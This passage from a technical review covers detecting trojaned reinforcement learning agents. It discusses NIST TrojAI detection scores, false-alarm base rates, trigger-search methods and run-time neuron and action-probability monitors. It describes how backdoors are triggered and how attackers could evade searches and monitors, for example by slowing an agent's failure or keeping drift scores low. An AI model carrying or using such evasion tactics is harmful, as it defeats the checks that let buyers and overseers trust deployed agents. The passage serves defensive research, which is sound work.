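| Colorful Memory: attack success rate (100%) | 89% | 85% |
| Safety Gymnasium: success rate in the first listed environment (98.5%) | 94% | 84% |
| Safety Gymnasium: success rate in the second listed environment (88%) | 92% | 87% |

In all four rows, better-trained agents were harder to classify, although the differences in attack success are within the margins of error and only eight agents fell below the first cut-off. This pattern is bad for defenders, because an attacker who wants a contractor's agent to pass inspection has good reason to keep training until it performs both behaviours well. In Safety Gymnasium, deeper and narrower networks were also harder to classify, as were agents whose second block sat at certain angles to the car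 (82% correct, against 95%).

### What an alarm would mean to a buyer

ROC-AUC does not depend on how common trojans are, but the probability that a flagged agent is trojaned does. A hypothetical detector that flags 95% of trojaned agents and 5% of clean ones would be better than the average verdict in either of the last two rounds.

If half of all agents are trojaned, a flagged agent is trojaned 95% of the time. Now suppose that one agent in 1,000 is trojaned, and that buyers test 100,000 of them. The detector flags 95 of the 100 trojaned agents and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so the chance that a flagged agent is trojaned is

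$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

Nobody knows the true proportion of trojaned agents, but it is surely far below half for most buyers. A second detector would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. An agent flagged by both would then be trojaned about 27% of the time. TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team, but two detectors trained on the same labelled agents are unlikely to be fully independent.

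A low rate of true alarms is acceptable if each alarm is easy to check. Weight analysis makes checking difficult because it gives the buyer a probability but no trigger to test on the agent. Perspecta and its partners at Indiana University proposed using weight analysis as a quick first screen and then searching for a trigger in the suspicious models.

### Larger models and unfamiliar trojans

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models when a reference set of clean and trojaned examples is available, and gets much worse on large, complex ones. This is because a small network has little spare capacity, so a trojan has to change individual weights a lot, while a large network can spread the same trojan over many tiny changes. A larger network also has more features, so the classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid fitting noise. ICSI's accuracy fell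 as models got larger when the team kept the image dataset and trigger type fixed, though it warned that architectures are not strictly comparable.

The two lava rounds fit this account but do not prove it. Between them, the average agent file grew from 0.3 to 69 megabytes, and the ICSI and linear detectors both lost accuracy. But the trigger also changed, from an unnatural shift in the observations to a natural arrangement of lava, and either change could explain the drop. Huster and colleagues list the best competing detector on Randomized LavaWorld at 1.0, so at least one detector worked well on the larger agents.

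Four teams ranked the language models perfectly in a small round in April 2024. In the program's last language-model detection round, in October 2024, every detector scored below 0.6, with a cross-entropy above 1.0, which is worse than guessing 0.5 for every model. The models' size may not be the only reason for these poor scores, since NIST also supplied very few example models in some of its later rounds.

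A change in the type of trojan can lower detectors' scores as much as a change in size. In an object-detection round whose test models had different triggers from the training models, the linear detector fell to 0.52 and ICSI's to 0.75. The only detector to score above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion. But when Huster and colleagues trained a sorted detector on small image classifiers with one trigger and tested it on another, it still scored between 0.83 and 1.0. The hidden agents in each reinforcement learning round closely resembled the examples, so the published scores are for the easy case. Detectors built for one early image round often did poorly on models from another, and Reese and colleagues call overfitting to a particular round a constant challenge.

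The trojans in these agents were also reliable, because NIST required a high attack success rate. An attacker who can try many times could use a less reliable trojan. When the evaluators tested the four detectors with perfect scores from April 2024 on 12 language models with less reliable trojans, the worst detector dropped to about chance. In an earlier question-answering round, the same kind of test lowered the typical score by less than 0.05.

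Reese and colleagues leave several problems to others, including trojans in groups of learning agents, treacherous turns in reinforcement learning, and agents built on language models. They also want methods that need few or no labelled examples.

Researchers can still use much of the program's material. The documentation points to a leaderboard that NIST maintains, and the final report does not mark any of the last three reinforcement learning rounds as archived. The training agents for Colorful Memory and Safety Gymnasium are available for download. NIST has listed the Colorful Memory test agents in a public catalogue, so, like the LavaWorld test agents, they no longer provide a blind test.

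Another collection, "Leftovers", holds models that NIST trained for TrojAI but did not release with the rounds. Some were extras, and others failed the criteria for accuracy or attack success. NIST warns that none should be considered high quality. If the collection includes reinforcement learning agents, they could be used to test whether a detector can tell a trojaned agent from a clean one that performs poorly, which the rounds mostly did not test.

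## Experiments in trigger search and run-time defence

The detectors in NIST's rounds learned from labelled example agents. A buyer with one suspect agent and no labelled examples can still search for a trigger in simulation before using the agent, or monitor the agent while it runs. Researchers outside the competition have tried both, mostly on agents they trained themselves.

### Training an opponent to find the trigger

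*PolicyCleanse* looks for triggers like those in BACKDOORL, where an opponent's moves set off the trojan. The defender must be able to run the suspect agent in its environment and read its rewards, but doesn't need its weights. The method freezes the suspect agent and trains a new opponent that gains whatever reward the suspect loses:

1. The opponent acts for 10 steps against a humanoid, or 40 against an ant.
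2. It then stands still for 50 steps while the suspect plays on, because a triggered agent takes time to fail.
3. The opponent earns a bonus of 1,000 if the humanoid falls or the ant's reward is abnormally low, and a penalty of 1,000 otherwise.
4. The defender repeats the training from different random starts. One success is enough to label the agent trojaned.

For ants, "abnormally low" has an exact definition. Let $L$ be the suspect's total reward over the 50 steps with its sign reversed, and compare it with 500 games against a motionless opponent. The result counts as a trigger if

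$$\frac{L - \mathrm{median}}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}} \ge 4$$

where MAD is the median distance of those 500 results from their own median.

The researchers tested 50 trojaned and 50 clean agents per game. They found a trigger in every trojaned agent and none in the clean ones, although a search from a single start succeeded as little as 11.6% of the time for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. They report that three starts were enough to find every trojan. This can hardly be true of the hardest ants, since three independent tries at 11.6% would succeed only 31% of the time.

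The clean agents were also an imperfect control. All the trojaned agents had LSTM memory, but in three of the four games the clean agents had none, so the clean agents could not have stayed in a losing state after the opponent stopped moving. In the fourth, Sumo, both kinds had memory, but the trojaned agents were so sensitive that even an untrained opponent could trigger them.

To repair an agent, the method replaces its actions in the failed games with better ones and retrains it on a mix of corrected and normal games. This raised win rates by at least 3 percentage points more than the retraining in BACKDOORL did.

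An attacker who knows about the search can evade it by making the agent fail more slowly. In the experimenters' own test this worked in all four games, but the agents took 14% to 59% longer to fail, and in three games the trigger had little effect left. The experimenters acknowledge that a better attack might evade this search without these drawbacks.

### Search as planning

*Plan2Cleanse* searches over the opponent's action sequences directly, using Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method known from programs that play Go. The method grows a tree in which each node is a situation and each branch is an action the opponent could take there. It repeats four steps:

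1. Follow promising branches to the edge of the tree.
2. Add a new opponent action, drawn either from all possible actions or from those nearest the best one so far.
3. Simulate what the suspect agent does next, and score how badly it performs.
4. Pass the score back up the tree, so that later rounds concentrate on sequences that hurt the agent.

If $R_t$ is the suspect agent's reward at step $t$, the score of an opponent action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ is

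$$Q(s_t, a_t) = -R_t + \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}} Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Because of the maximum, a single disastrous continuation is enough to make an action look promising. The defender then replays the best sequences to check that they reliably cause the failure.

The experimenters built ten trojaned agents for each environment. Besides the ant and humanoid races, they used a simulated mobile-phone network in which one malicious device sends a sequence of signals to a trojaned controller. They varied how readily the controller reacted to its trigger. The table shows the share of random starts from which each method found a trigger within 1,000 episodes.

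| Trojaned agent | Random search | *PolicyCleanse* | *Plan2Cleanse* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network, reacts almost every time | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, reacts sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, rarely reacts | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The tree search improved most on the older method in cases where the trojan's reaction was weakest. It needed 46 simulation steps per trigger for humanoids, compared with 765 for the older method, and 384 for ants, compared with 1,296. It found no triggers in clean agents. The sequences it found were closer to the planted trigger than ordinary play was, which suggests that it had found the backdoor rather than an unrelated weakness.

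Random search did about as well as a trained opponent on the ants. The huge number of possible sequences is therefore a poor guide to how hard a trigger is to find, at least when many similar sequences also work.

The method needs a simulator in which the defender can choose the opponent's moves, return to earlier situations and read the rewards, but it doesn't need the agent's weights. If the agent has memory, the simulator must restore that memory too, or replay the game from the start. The defender also has to decide what counts as failure, such as a fall or a lost connection.

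The Atari version instead masks one cell of the screen at a time to find the cell whose masking changes the agent's action. It makes a stronger assumption, that the screens already show the trigger, so it can locate a patch in recorded play but cannot discover an unknown one before deployment.

A defender can also use the search results to protect an agent while it is running. When an opponent's move resembles part of a known trigger, the defender simulates several alternative responses and picks the best. In the humanoid race, this raised the triggered agent's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 47.0% for a clean agent. Looking ahead probably improves play in general, so blocking the backdoor probably accounts for only part of the gain. For ants, the defended agent's win rate was 31.3%, compared with 40.3% for the older retraining method. Each replanned move requires about 2,000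 simulated steps.

### The Turing Institute's activation monitor

TrojAI's program manager, Kristopher Reese, said in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* that the Alan Turing Institute in Britain had used TrojAI data to develop a kind of firewall for reinforcement learning. He probably meant the work presented in *Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 2024 Black Hat talk on detecting backdoors in real time.

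The published work is less closely connected to TrojAI than Reese describes. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) used Ashcraft and Karra's lava environment but trained their own two agents, one clean and one backdoored. They do not mention using NIST's agents, and they considered the competition's approach impractical for most users because it requires so many trained examples.

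Vyas and colleagues began with an existing defence by Bharti and colleagues, which filters each observation to remove anything unlike the clean observations collected earlier. In Breakout, the filter removed a 3×3 patch but not a trigger that looked like a missing tile in the wall. Vyas and colleagues call the missing tile in-distribution, though they also say the game's mechanics could not produce it. Running the filter took several days, longer than training the agent.

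So they monitored the agent's neurons instead of its observations. The trigger was again a cross of lava. Their detector works as follows:

1. Record the activity of 64 neurons in the agent's actor network over 10,000 episodes without the trigger.
2. Set a normal range for each neuron, for instance from the 2nd to the 98th percentile.
3. Count how many activations fall outside their range during use.
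4. Raise an alarm if the count passes a threshold.

The best version caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without. Its ROC-AUC reached 0.98. The computation is light enough to run alongside the agent, and an operator could use the alarm to switch to a fallback. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, from Bentham's Gaze, gives the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver.

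This result is promising, but it comes from one backdoored agent. Vyas and colleagues tried nine pairs of percentile limits and 80 thresholds, and a defender who had never seen the trigger would not know which combination worked best. They do not report how the clean agent's neurons responded to the same cross. If those responses were equally unusual, the detector would be reacting to a rare scene rather than a backdoor. They also do not report how many steps before the harm the alarm is raised, which matters when the harm is a single step into lava. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, an agent that runs 1,000 normal episodes a day would be interrupted about 30 times a day.

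In *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vyas (2025) later named the method Neural Watchdog and acknowledged that its evaluation was limited to benchmarks such as MiniGrid and Atari.

### Monitoring the agent's choices

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, monitor the probabilities that the policy assigns to its actions. From clean runs, they calculate the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability of each action $k$. During use, each step gets a drift score

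$$D_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

where $p_{t,k}$ is the current probability of action $k$. Suppose that there are four actions, each with a mean probability of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the policy suddenly gives one action 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, the score is (36 + 4 + 4 + 4)/2 = 24.

The detector judges a whole run by combining the average score with the share of steps that have rare scores. It raises an alarm when the result exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs, so about 5% of clean runs cause a false alarm. In contests between agents, it also tracks how quickly the distribution of scores changes.

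A separate rule corrects the agent's actions. After five high scores in a row, the system has a 0.5 probability of replacing each action with the most common action at that time step in clean runs. The table compares the results with those of SHINE, a defence that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent.

| Task | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, SHINE | Trigger, Yu and colleagues |
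|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, average score | 445.3 | 33.1 | 570.9 | 517.8 |
| You Shall Not Pass, wins | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.2% | 47.8% |
| Run to Goal (ants), wins | 49.9% | 18.8% | 45.2% | 49.7% |
| Sumo, wins | 33.0% | 15.9% | 35.8% | 36.6% |

The whole procedure took 35 minutes on Atari, compared with 6.75 hours for SHINE. The defence also recovered 98% of the performance lost to a trigger spread over time, compared with 88% for SHINE. This trigger was a patch that appeared in a different corner of the screen at each of four consecutive steps.

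The recovery in Breakout is surprising because the replacement action depends only on the time step, not on where the ball is. Atari games vary little from one run to the next, which may explain why the method works. In a less predictable environment, the usual action for step 200 could be a bad one. The five-step rule is another weakness, since a trojan that needs only one bad action would do its damage before the correction began.

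The comparison with SHINE also needs some caution, because *Plan2Cleanse* reports that SHINE's published Atari results could not be reproduced, even with SHINE's official code and help from its first author.

Yu and colleagues claim that they can spot an active trojan and, more strongly, that backdoored policies leave detectable traces even without the trigger. They plot drift scores for clean and backdoored policies and find a wider spread than normal in backdoored Breakout agents and a narrower one in Sumo. But in describing their single-agent method, they call a backdoored policy indistinguishable from a clean one on normal inputs, and their detection tests concern trigger activations. The stronger claim is plausible, given that weight-based and Jacobian detectors identified trojaned agents without showing them a trigger, but these experiments don't test it properly.

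Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the clean statistics may need recalibrating for new opponents or an updated policy, and that they have not tested attackers who train a trojan to keep its drift score low. They also leave continuous actions to future work, yet the humanoids and ants in their tests have continuous controls, and the published formula requires a finite list of actions. They do not explain how they applied the formula to these agents, which makes their results on BACKDOORL's triggers harder to assess.

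### A trigger in hand or a guard on duty

A successful search gives the buyer a sequence to replay in front of the supplier. The sequence might reveal an accidental weakness rather than a planted trojan, but either would be a good reason to reject the agent.

A failed search is harder to interpret. Suppose a buyer thinks there is an even chance that a network controller contains a trojan of the rarely reacting kind. The tree search would find its trigger from 73.5% of starts, so after one failed search the chance of a trojan is

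$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.265}{0.5 \times 0.265 + 0.5} \approx 21\%$$

With the older search, which succeeds from 12.1% of starts, it would still be 47%. More starts would help. These figures apply only to trojans like those in the experiments, and nobody knows the success rate against unfamiliar kinds of trigger. *Plan2Cleanse* acknowledges that its search can miss rare triggers.

A run-time monitor doesn't need to find the trigger in advance, and it can keep working after the buyer has finished inspecting the agent. This is valuable because some attacks, such as those of Vyas and colleagues in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, need no access to training. But the monitor acts only once the trojan has started to activate in a deployed agent, and an alarm is useful only if there is a safe fallback and enough time to reach it. A robot can often stop, but not if it is a humanoid that is already falling.

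Neither the tree-search team nor Yu and colleagues tested their methods on TrojAI's agents, so their results can't be compared with the scores from NIST's rounds. Colorful Memory would be a demanding test for both. The search would have to cover wall colours instead of an opponent's moves, and near misses would give it little guidance. Monitoring the action probabilities might not help either, because a triggered agent turns towards the wrong object, and clean agents make the same turn whenever that object is the right one.
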